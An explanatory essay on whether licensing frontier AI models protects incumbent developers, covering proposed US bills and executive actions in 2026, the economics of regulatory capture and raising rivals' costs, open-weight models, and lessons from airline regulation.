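# Does licensing frontier AI protect incumbents, and does the case for it weaken if progress slows?

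## What licensing, compute thresholds and pre-deployment approval mean

Frontier AI licensing is a proposal to require companies to get government permission before they train or release the most capable general-purpose AI models, which policy writers call frontier models. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Supporters point to aviation, medicines and banking, where firms already need a regulator's approval to operate. They argue that a developer's own assurance of safety is not enough to justify releasing a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

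Critics reply that a licence mainly protects the companies that already have one. Incumbents, the developers already at the frontier when a rule takes effect, have lawyers, testing teams and contacts in government. An entrant, a firm or open project trying to reach the same market, usually has few of these. Some critics add that the loss of competition may be justified while each new model is far more dangerous than the last, but becomes harder to defend if new models stop getting much better.

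Both sides use "licensing" for rules of very different strength. A strong objection to letting the state forbid training may have little force against a requirement to publish test results. The table lists the main rules by how much power they give the state, from least to most.

| Instrument | Who can block what | When |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Nobody can block a model; a regulator can penalise a firm that hides or misstates what it must report | After the failure to report |
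| Third-party audit | The auditor can block nothing alone; a regulator or court can act on the findings if the law allows | Before or after release |
| Pre-deployment approval | A regulator can block the release of one model | Before release, and often again after a major change |
| Licence for the developer | A regulator can block a firm's whole frontier programme, training included | Before work starts, and later by revoking the licence |

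Several American states already have disclosure laws. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei lists three that Anthropic, the company he runs, supported: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. He says they aim to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, so that lawmakers can learn about the risks before they write stricter rules.

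An audit adds an outside examiner. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early white paper, calls for auditors with real expertise, close access to the model and enough time, because a shallow audit gives false assurance. The consequences of a bad finding depend on the surrounding law, and they are narrow in a draft federal bill that Anthropic has circulated. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review each large developer and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. A model would remain legal unless a federal judge in Washington halted it at the department's request. The department could make that request only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and only if the risk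 came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

Pre-deployment approval reverses that default. The developer has to wait for the regulator to decide, and is the one harmed by delay. How much it is harmed depends on how long the review can take. Under the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to examine a covered model and could extend that by 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

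Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing a model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call that a full licensing regime, which is fair because a permit required for each model is a licence for that model. They rate a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, as stronger still. Under this discussion draft from three members of the House, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal as well as external use. Testing before internal use matters because a company can run a powerful model for its own research for months without selling it, and a rule about public release would not cover that.

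A developer licence applies to the firm rather than to a model. Anderljung and colleagues describe what a regulator might require of a company before it could train a frontier model: security good enough to prevent theft of the model, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she has not yet introduced as a bill, goes much further. Congress would have to charter any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charters would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval, so her scheme combines a licence for the firm with approval of the model.

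### Who falls under the rules

Few of these proposals are meant for every AI developer, so they need a way to decide which developers are covered. One option is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 FLOP as an example threshold. They liked that the test is simple and that a developer can tell before training whether it will cross the threshold. A company that can buy that much computing can probably also afford to comply. But they also noted that as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a fixed threshold gradually comes to correspond to a higher level of capability.

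The burden a compute threshold imposes depends on what a company must do after crossing it. The company might have to send a form to a ministry, or it might have to stop and wait for a permit. Two laws with the same threshold can therefore have very different effects on competition, so anyone who objects to "compute thresholds" needs to specify which duty they mean.

Legislators can also set thresholds in money. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the computing for the system's training must have cost more than $100 million, and a company that provides the system to outside users must have made at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts summarise it, would bind developers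 of very large models only if their yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. Such tests are meant to exclude small firms. A third option, which the US government chose in June 2026, is to measure what a model can do.

### Where the proposal came from

Licensing entered mainstream politics on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. He also said that new rules should not hold back smaller companies and open-source projects. Critics have cited the testimony ever since because the head of the best-known AI company was asking the government to decide which other companies could enter the field.

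Like Altman, Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, called for a licensing regime. Anderljung and colleagues quote him at length in a white paper published the same year. The paper has 24 authors, from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they did not all endorse every claim in it. They are more hesitant about licensing than the paper's reputation might suggest. They discuss voluntary standards first, then legal mandates with fines, and licences last. They would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could create an excessive burden.

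They suggest two points at which a licence might apply. A deployment licence resembles the approval of a medicine, which a company may sell only after proper testing. A development licence is rarer, and the precedents they cite are experimental aircraft and the American register of people who handle dangerous pathogens. They argue for requiring a licence this early because thieves can steal a model before its release, and because a company may put it to consequential use without releasing it.

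The white paper also raises many of the critics' objections. Its authors warn that a licensing regime could centralise power in the companies that hold the licences. They also warn of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public, because the regulator would depend on the companies' expertise. And they worry that governments would abuse the power to decide which models exist. Their remedies include subsidies for smaller developers, powers against the abuse of market dominance, and waiting periods before officials may move to firms they once regulated. The scheme assumes that highly capable models will continue to need resources that only a handful of actors have. If millions could build them, the authors expect that regulators would have to shift their focus to how models are used and how to defend against misuse.

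Three years later, the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, convinced Amodei that the evidence had arrived. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a law written then might have produced paperwork while missing the danger. He now wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model with unacceptable risks, subject to safeguards against political favouritism. This is close to pre-deployment approval, and it appears to give the state more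 discretion than Anthropic's later draft bill, with its judge and high damage figures. In the autumn Amodei also called for frontier development itself to slow down.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. It writes rules, examines its members and punishes those who break them, and a broker that deals with the public generally has to belong. A similar body for AI could end up anywhere between an audit scheme and a licence. Expulsion would embarrass a company if membership were optional, but if membership were compulsory it would put the company out of business, and the industry's own organisation would therefore decide who could operate.

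### The position in December 2026

No US federal statute requires a licence to develop or release an AI model. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that before the summer some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is milder than that idea suggested. It directs government agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new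 models.

That clause says only that this part of the order creates no power to license, though Tech Policy Press read it as forbidding an FDA for AI. It does not affect whatever powers agencies may claim under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department claimed one, issuing an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched both off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog found no single body of law that squarely supported the directive.

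On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Altman had been more favourable to requiring government permission when he spoke to the Senate in 2023.

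Commentators disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said that a developer now needs the government's permission to release a frontier model. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, speaks of "de facto licensing" under a framework that is voluntary in name only. Lawfare, a legal publication, treated licensing as an unsettled question and noted reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models of comparable ability. Lawfare's caution seems right, because a licensing system ordinarily has a known test and a permit for those who pass it. Here the benchmark is classified, and the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. The administration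 has an informal veto of doubtful legality, and developers cannot look up its terms. Hashim and colleagues nonetheless see the MONITOR Act as writing current practice into law, so the veto and a licence may differ little for the companies concerned.

The White House still publicly prefers cooperating with AI companies to regulating them. The vice president praised that approach on 29 September, when the White House unveiled a further executive order and an industry accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). At a meeting on 3 December the signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to a voluntary third-party audit, for which they will hire the auditor themselves by the end of the month. They will also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January (CNA, 2026, *US administration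 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

Congress has not passed any of the bills described above or the less prescriptive FRONTIER Act, and any still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. Many of them campaigned on AI, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form the Democrats' effort will take.

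Outside the United States, China comes closest to a standing permit system. Since August 2023, it has required providers of public generative-AI services that can sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator. These rules apply regardless of how much computation went into the model. The European Union's AI Act imposes testing and reporting duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models but does not require a permit before release.

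### The argument in four premises

The claim that licensing protects incumbents, and that a slowdown would weaken the case for it, depends on four premises:

1. Licensing, pre-deployment approval and the thresholds that trigger them burden entrants more than incumbents.
2. Incumbents shape these rules.
3. Only a fast-growing danger justifies the cost to competition.
4. A slowdown in capability gains removes the growth in danger, while the cost remains or rises.

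The premises are tested separately below because they call for different evidence. The burden on entrants is an economic question that can be checked against the record of older licensed industries. Evidence of influence over the rules can be found in lobbying and in the texts of laws. What could justify the burden is partly a judgement about values. The last premise is conditional, since broad gains in capability had not stalled by December 2026. The first two premises, if true, hold at any speed of progress, and somebody could accept both and still want licences. Only premises 3 and 4 connect the argument to a slowdown.

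## How a licence can keep new firms out

A licence is a barrier to entry because a firm without one may not operate. Critics of AI licensing also claim that it burdens new firms more than established ones, even when both are free to apply. Economists worked out the reasoning behind that claim decades before frontier AI existed.

### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He asked why an industry with political influence would seek rules when it could ask for cash. He reasoned that a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it, whereas control over entry keeps the gains with existing firms. He predicted that every industry or occupation with enough political power would seek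 that control. Licensing is an effective way to restrict entry because practising without a licence is a criminal offence.

Stigler's own evidence on licensing was thin. He looked at when American states first licensed eleven occupations, including barbers, lawyers and veterinarians. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was larger or more concentrated in big cities, because its members could then lobby more effectively. His nine statistically significant results all fit this prediction, but more than half of his estimates were not significant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust". A contributor to ProMarket, which the University of Chicago's Stigler Center publishes, calls his most famous line an overclaim. Readers now treat the article as the founding text on "regulatory capture", but Stigler did not use the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point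 out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained how rules that protect businesses from competition can win public support. While reviewing proposed regulations for the government in the 1970s, he had been surprised to meet industry representatives who feared that he would succeed in removing costly rules. His explanation drew on the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the closures removed their legal competitors for a day. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

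The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the analogy to AI, casting safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere, but argues that the resulting rules are the same as if the industry alone had lobbied for them. The analogy helps explain why a bad rule might pass, but it doesn't show that any particular rule is bad, since the Baptists may have been right about alcohol whoever else supported them.

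### How a cost can be an advantage

Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983) gave the standard explanation of why a company would welcome a rule that costs it money in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a short paper for the Federal Trade Commission. They argue that the company can profit if the rule raises its rivals' costs by enough. Their example is a compulsory product standard, which might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

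Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals who take the market price as given. When a rule raises the rivals' costs, they produce less and the price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. With the terms slightly rearranged, the condition is:

ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

Here ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and ΔMC is the rise in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit). σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities measure how strongly buyers (ε) and the rivals (εₛ) respond to a change in price. The right-hand side is how much the price would rise if the dominant firm kept its output the same.

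In an invented example, a rule adds $4 a unit to the rivals' costs and $1 to the dominant firm's. The dominant firm has half the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2. The price then rises by $2, so the dominant firm makes $1 more on every unit it sells, after covering its own extra cost. If buyers could easily go elsewhere, ε would be larger, the price would rise by less and the gain could disappear.

A rule that treats every firm alike can also help an industry that is already hard to enter. Salop and Scheffman show that industry profits can rise if marginal costs go up faster than average costs and buyers have few alternatives. In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), a later and fuller version of the model, they found that the price could even fall and that the effect on total welfare was ambiguous.

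The formula fits a frontier licence only loosely. Most of a licence's costs are fixed, because a developer pays for security and testing however many customers it has, so the cost of serving one more customer hardly changes. A licence would therefore protect incumbents mainly by discouraging other firms from entering, a possibility that Salop and Scheffman mention but do not develop. The older theory dealt mostly with variable costs, as Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, which extends the theory to fixed ones.

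### Protection by design and protection as a side effect

Stigler and Yandle describe barriers that someone in the industry wants and works to get. But a rule can also protect large firms as a side effect, without any capture, because fixed costs weigh more heavily on small firms. The economist Sam Peltzman, who defends a milder version of Stigler's theory, gives the example of American medicines. Requiring proof that a drug is safe and effective may well benefit the public on balance, but large firms can bear the expense far better than small innovators, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

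The public argument about AI tends to confuse the motive behind a rule with its effect. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI "czar", has repeatedly accused Dario Amodei of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Amodei replied in August 2026 that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and he pointed to exemptions in the laws it has supported. Both men's remarks appear in a *Fortune* column by Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Sacks's claim is about motive, so testing it requires evidence about lobbying. Amodei's point about exemptions is more useful here, because an exemption changes what a small firm pays, whatever its sponsor wanted. Even a sincere proposal could keep new firms out through costs, delays, the discretion it gives officials or a shortage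 of people to carry out the tests.

### Fixed compliance costs

Suppose holding a licence costs any developer $10 million a year in security staff, testing and paperwork. A developer with an annual budget of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, while one with a budget of $50 million would spend 20% and might never start. If the law exempts the smaller firm, only the larger one pays.

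The example overstates the gap under most current American proposals. A firm with $50 million a year cannot build a frontier model, and the high thresholds in those proposals would exempt it. A realistic entrant might spend $1 billion a year. The same licence would take 1% of that budget, which is a burden but a small one compared with the cost of computing. Amodei says that the need for computing power tends to concentrate the industry, with or without regulation.

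But budget shares leave out one advantage of incumbents, which already employ security engineers and testing teams and so would have spent part of the $10 million anyway. An entrant has to hire those people before it has a product to sell. The regulator may not adjust its demands for entrants because, as Yandle observed, officials prefer simple, uniform rules that are easy to enforce and look fair.

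The size of the real costs is much less certain than which firms would feel them most. The R Street Institute says that compliance costs fall disproportionately on smaller firms and potential entrants, but gives no figure. A useful estimate would have to specify which rule it covers, since publishing a safety policy once a year is far cheaper than having outsiders test every model. It would also have to exclude what developers already spend on safety by choice. Any total for a bill that Congress has not passed, with tests that a regulator has yet to write, would depend heavily on guesses about what the regulator will require. The $10 million figure above illustrates how a fixed cost works and is not a forecast.

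Kahn thinks critics make too much of such costs. He writes that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and that large chains probably comply more easily than family businesses, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He has a point that regulation and competition can coexist. But frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so losing one serious challenger could matter much more than losing a few would-be entrants in a market with 3,000 sellers.

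### Waiting time

Sacks argued against the delay in August 2026, when he called the proposed AI regulator a "DMV for AI", after the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans queue for driving licences. He said models would line up for testing and approval, and China would not adopt the same constraints. In the spoken version, which Freedom Bunker reproduced, he added that American regulators take years to approve new aircraft and medicines, and predicted that the scheme would become "pure regulatory capture".

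A queue for approval delays new models. Whether it protects incumbents depends on who waits and for how long. If the leading developer finishes a model in January, a follower finishes an equally good one in July, and each waits three months for approval, they release in April and October. Customers lose out by getting both models later, but the follower is still six months behind, as it would have been without the queue.

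That result assumes that the follower works independently. Some followers learn by studying a rival's model once it is on sale. If this follower needs six months to study the model, it cannot start until April and finishes in October. After its own wait, it releases its model the following January. Its lag has grown from six months to nine, although the regulator treated both companies the same.

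Waiting for a licence can also hurt an entrant more than an incumbent, even if both wait equally long. An entrant that spends $20 million a month on staff and computing, and has nothing else to sell, would need $60 million to cover a three-month wait. It would have to raise that money from investors who do not yet know whether the model will pass. An incumbent may have much larger bills, but it can keep selling last year's model while it waits. The entrant may well wait longer, which would add to its costs, if it has never been through the process and has no staff who know what the examiners want.

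Delay costs incumbents money too. *What Should Be Done*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in June 2026, says that developers recover much of the enormous cost of training in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay uses up some of that time. The newsletter's author had helped to write the administration's AI Action Plan. The loss is greatest when competitors do not have to wait. If they all have to wait, the rival model that would end the profitable period also arrives later.

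A licensing delay that falls only on the leading firms does not protect them, though Sacks may be right that a queue would be bad policy. In June he said that the United States was only "six to nine months ahead" of China, as quoted in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. If so, a three-month wait that applied only to American companies would cut the lead to between three and six months, which would hurt American incumbents and help their foreign challengers. Smaller American firms that the law exempts would also gain, since they could release models at once while the leaders waited.

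Legislators can set the length of the wait. The 60-day limit in the American AI Security Act, for example, would rule out the multi-year waits that Sacks describes in aviation and medicine. It would not help a company that fails the review or has to rebuild its model to pass.

### Official discretion

A firm can plan for a cost or a delay if it knows what the regulator will require, but in the summer of 2026 firms did not know. According to Hyperdimensional, officials did not know which safety standard would satisfy them, so they would refuse any developer's request to release a model to the general public.

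*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI got out of government restrictions within weeks through informal negotiation. A less prominent company might have found that harder. It would need to know which official to call and have something to offer, and its investors would need to believe that the talks would succeed. This is only a reasonable inference, because no entrant has yet had to try. In both documented cases, the government was restraining incumbents.

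Stigler's work gives some reason to doubt that officials always favour the largest firms. He noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the American government allocated quotas for imported oil in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%. Exemptions for small AI developers largely fit this pattern. But the small refiners already existed and could lobby. The R Street Institute points out that entrepreneurs who have not yet entered a market have no organisation to speak for them.

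A statute with a published test could therefore be better for an entrant than the present arrangement. Hyperdimensional compares AI with the cryptocurrency industry, where even committed libertarians came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable pressure from officials. The benefit would depend largely on how tightly the statute limited the regulator's discretion. If it said only that a model must be "safe", applicants would have to guess what that meant, as they do now.

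### Too few assessors

Few people can carry out the tests. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. She adds that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands. Outside auditors often lack the data and computing power they need. The government added to its own shortage in the spring of 2026, when senior officials dismissed a newly hired head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its main testing body, within days, according to Hyperdimensional.

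A shortage of assessors makes the other burdens heavier. If the law requires an outside test and only a few organisations can perform one, their fees rise and developers have to wait. A large developer can book assessors a year ahead or pay for a team to work permanently in its offices. An entrant with a single model has to take whatever slot is left, so it waits longer even though the same rules apply to both. The severity of the shortage depends on how many models need testing. A threshold that covered only a handful of developers would require far fewer assessors than one that covered every company adapting an existing model.

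Assessors may also have ties to the large companies. With so few experts, many of those outside these companies will have worked for one, or have friends who do. In September Sacks accused METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, of being "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and complained that the leading companies wanted such evaluators to police competitors who were not even at the frontier. His post, which appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), gave no details. Even if the accusation is unfair, such ties are a reasonable concern. An assessor with ties to one developer would learn the secrets of that developer's rivals and could delay their models. An entrant would struggle to prove bias in a technical judgement that few other people were qualified to check.

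### Why open-weight developers face a separate problem

A larger budget or a faster examiner would help most entrants, but neither would do much for the developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once people have copies, the developer cannot watch for misuse, repair a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. Anthropic could comply with the export directive in June by switching off its two models, but the developer of an open-weight model could not have done the same.

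Licence conditions written for companies that run models on their own computers may therefore amount to a ban on open release. Open models also face a harder safety test, because an examiner has to consider what a model could do after a user removes its safeguards. Sacks has warned that an industry standards body would be a "Trojan horse" whose voluntary standards would become compulsory and put open models at a disadvantage, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). Amodei says he wants rules that allow open weights while addressing their specific risks, but he has not yet shown that rules can do both for the most capable models.

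Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, made the fullest case against licensing on these grounds in July 2023. His essay, Howard (2023), *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, responds to the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Howard argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never serve a harmful purpose. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow access only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the developer still have the full model, which is far more powerful than the service, and they can use it to build better models faster than anyone outside, so their lead grows. In Howard's view, a licence makes that lead permanent, because a challenger must get permission before developing a model as good as the best one available.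 A small unelected board would decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world, and Howard thinks companies would try very hard to capture that board.

He would regulate high-risk uses of AI instead and require disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure. He also expects wide access to make society safer, because far more people would use the models for protection than for attack.

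Howard also argues in the essay that governments cannot enforce limits on training, since volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet and train a model together. If that were easy at the frontier, a licensing requirement would concentrate power much less than he fears. He could answer that the requirement would still bind every law-abiding company, leaving the most capable models to the licensed few and to people willing to break the law.

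Safety advocates, however, argue that open-weight models need testing before release because nobody can recall them afterwards. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a model on its own servers can still restrict the model the same day. Anderljung and colleagues argue that capabilities are hard to predict and that intensive testing is often needed to discover them, so rules that require too little testing before deployment may fail to prevent severe harm.

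Howard quotes this passage and calls it a non sequitur, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it, so developing one harms nobody. That is a reasonable objection to licensing the training of models, but a much weaker one to reviewing them before their weights are published, since publication gives the model to every possible user, including those whom no regulation of use will reach. His better argument is about defence. Whether open release makes people safer depends on whether defenders can use a new ability before attackers do, and that probably differs between software, which its makers can often patch in days, and disease.

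The advocates' reply also does little to justify licensing for milder harms. Zhang (2024) argues in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* that licensing chatbots would be unnecessary and would harm competition, because rival chatbots and other sources of information can correct much of the misinformation and bias that any one chatbot produces. A better-informed competitor can rebut a false statement, but it cannot take back working instructions for a biological weapon once they are in the wrong hands. The advocates want review before release to address dangers of that kind.

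## What happened to competition in other licensed industries

Governments have licensed airlines, medicines and medical devices for decades, long enough for economists to measure what happened to competition. The results vary, and much depends on whether the regulator was judging the need for another firm or the safety of a product.

### Airlines and permission to compete

Critics of AI licensing often cite the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled which airlines could fly between American states from 1938 to 1978. A September 2026 Townhall column, which its author said was mostly written by Anthropic's Claude, claims that the airlines captured the Board and that it never approved a new trunk carrier (a national scheduled airline). The claim about entry is correct. According to *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014), the Board's policy effectively ruled out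 any new trunk carrier after 1938.

The claim about capture is less accurate, because protecting the airlines was part of the Board's original purpose. They wanted protection from what they called destructive competition, and Congress wrote it into the 1938 law. Existing airlines kept their routes automatically. A newcomer had to persuade the Board that the public needed its service, and an established airline that wanted to fly a rival's route had to show that it would not harm the rival. The Board admitted some smaller airlines in the 1940s but largely confined them to feeder routes, and in 1978 they still carried less than 10% of traffic. Mergers reduced the original sixteen trunk carriers to eleven, even though air travel had grown by about 15% a year for four decades.

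Passengers had little choice of airline. In 1958 a single airline carried at least 90% of the traffic on 23 of the hundred largest routes, and two airlines together carried at least 90% on another 57. Passengers also paid more than those flying within California, where the Board had no power. In 1965 Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $11.43 to fly between Los Angeles and San Francisco, while the lowest fare between Boston and Washington, a route only 59 miles longer, was $24.65 on the same kind of aircraft. Borenstein and Rose cite an estimate that regulated fares in 1968 were between 20% and nearly 100% above the long-run cost of a competitive service.

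Yet the airlines did not make unusually high profits. Since they could not compete by cutting fares, they added flights, and by the early 1970s the average plane was more than half empty. Pilots also received part of the gains from faster and larger aircraft through higher pay. The profits of licensed AI developers may therefore not reflect all the harm from a licence, since the developers might spend the extra revenue from weak competition on higher salaries or wasteful projects.

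Congress ended controls on airline entry and fares in 1978. By 1984, 47 new airlines had joined the 23 that had been flying jets under the old system. Most of the newcomers soon failed or merged, and only two were still flying when Borenstein and Rose wrote. Competition on the average route still improved. On the Herfindahl index, where 1 means one firm has the whole market, concentration fell from about 0.55 in 1980 to 0.41 in 1986. It then rose, partly because the government allowed many mergers, and averaged about 0.46 between 2008 and 2011.

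The effect on fares is harder to establish. In 2011 fares were 26% lower than the CAB's old formula would have set them, which implies that passengers saved about $31 billion that year. But the formula assumed that planes were 55% full, and by 2011 they were 83% full. Borenstein and Rose calculate that the saving would disappear if regulated airlines had filled their planes equally well. Average inflation-adjusted fares also fell as quickly in the decade before deregulation as in the decade after. Deregulation may be why airlines filled more of their seats, however, so the saving could still be real. The evidence that the CAB kept out competitors is much stronger than the evidence for any single estimate of what this cost passengers.

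### Certifying what is safe

Before Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, an airline had to show both that it could fly safely and that the market needed it. Afterward it had to show only that it could fly safely. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to certify aircraft, crews and airlines, and dozens of new firms met its safety requirements.

This difference between entry licensing and safety certification limits what we can infer about AI from the CAB's record. The MONITOR Act, the American AI Security Act and Amodei's proposal all concern the dangers of a model, and none would have a regulator decide whether the country needs another developer. Jayapal's charters may come closer to the CAB's approach, because Congress would decide which of the largest AI companies could operate. A safety regulator could also move toward entry licensing if it began to treat competition itself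 as a danger, as the CAB's founders did.

*Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a review of the research, found little evidence that competition made flying more dangerous, a fear many people held in the 1980s. The risk of death on an American domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86, continuing a long decline.

The evidence on the new airlines' safety was mixed. One study put the risk of death at 1 in 870,000 flights on new airlines, against 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. But only three of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, with one fatal accident each, and together they flew too little for three accidents to give a reliable rate. Another study covered all accidents, which were far more common, and found that new airlines had fewer than half as many as established ones after adjusting for other differences. Its author suggested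 that the FAA may have watched the newcomers more closely. Safety would be even harder to compare in AI, because the feared disasters are rarer than air crashes and regulators could not wait for enough of them to learn whether entrants are more dangerous.

Rose's own study of 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 also supports a mild version of the case for protection. A five-percentage-point increase in an airline's profit margin was associated with about 5% fewer accidents the next year, and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The link seemed strongest among small and medium-sized airlines. If AI developers behave in the same way, fierce competition could lead the weaker ones to spend less on safety. But this supports minimum safety standards at least as much as it supports keeping firms out, since an inspector can require an airline to do maintenance whatever its profits.

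Stricter safety rules seem to have made commuter airlines safer. These airlines flew small planes on short routes and had a much worse safety record than the jet carriers. In 1978 the FAA tightened its requirements for them, demanding better-qualified pilots, more training and maintenance, and a minimum list of equipment. Passenger deaths per million boardings fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Most of the improvement came from fewer accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and bad weather, which the new rules addressed. The rules are therefore a likely cause, though comparing two periods cannot rule out other explanations.

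Certification also needs enough inspectors. Oster (2012) reports that in 1987 some people feared the rush of new airlines had overtaxed the FAA's inspectors and that the harm was still to come. He found no large effect of new entrants on safety. The shortage of AI assessors raises the same worry.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, is based mainly on the FAA's certification of aircraft types. It counts two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and its publication, with more than ten million flights a year. The count predates the January 2025 collision between a passenger jet and an army helicopter over Washington, which killed 67 people. It also leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346. The FAA had certified that aircraft and had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Even so,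 flying is extremely safe compared with other transport, and certification probably deserves some of the credit.

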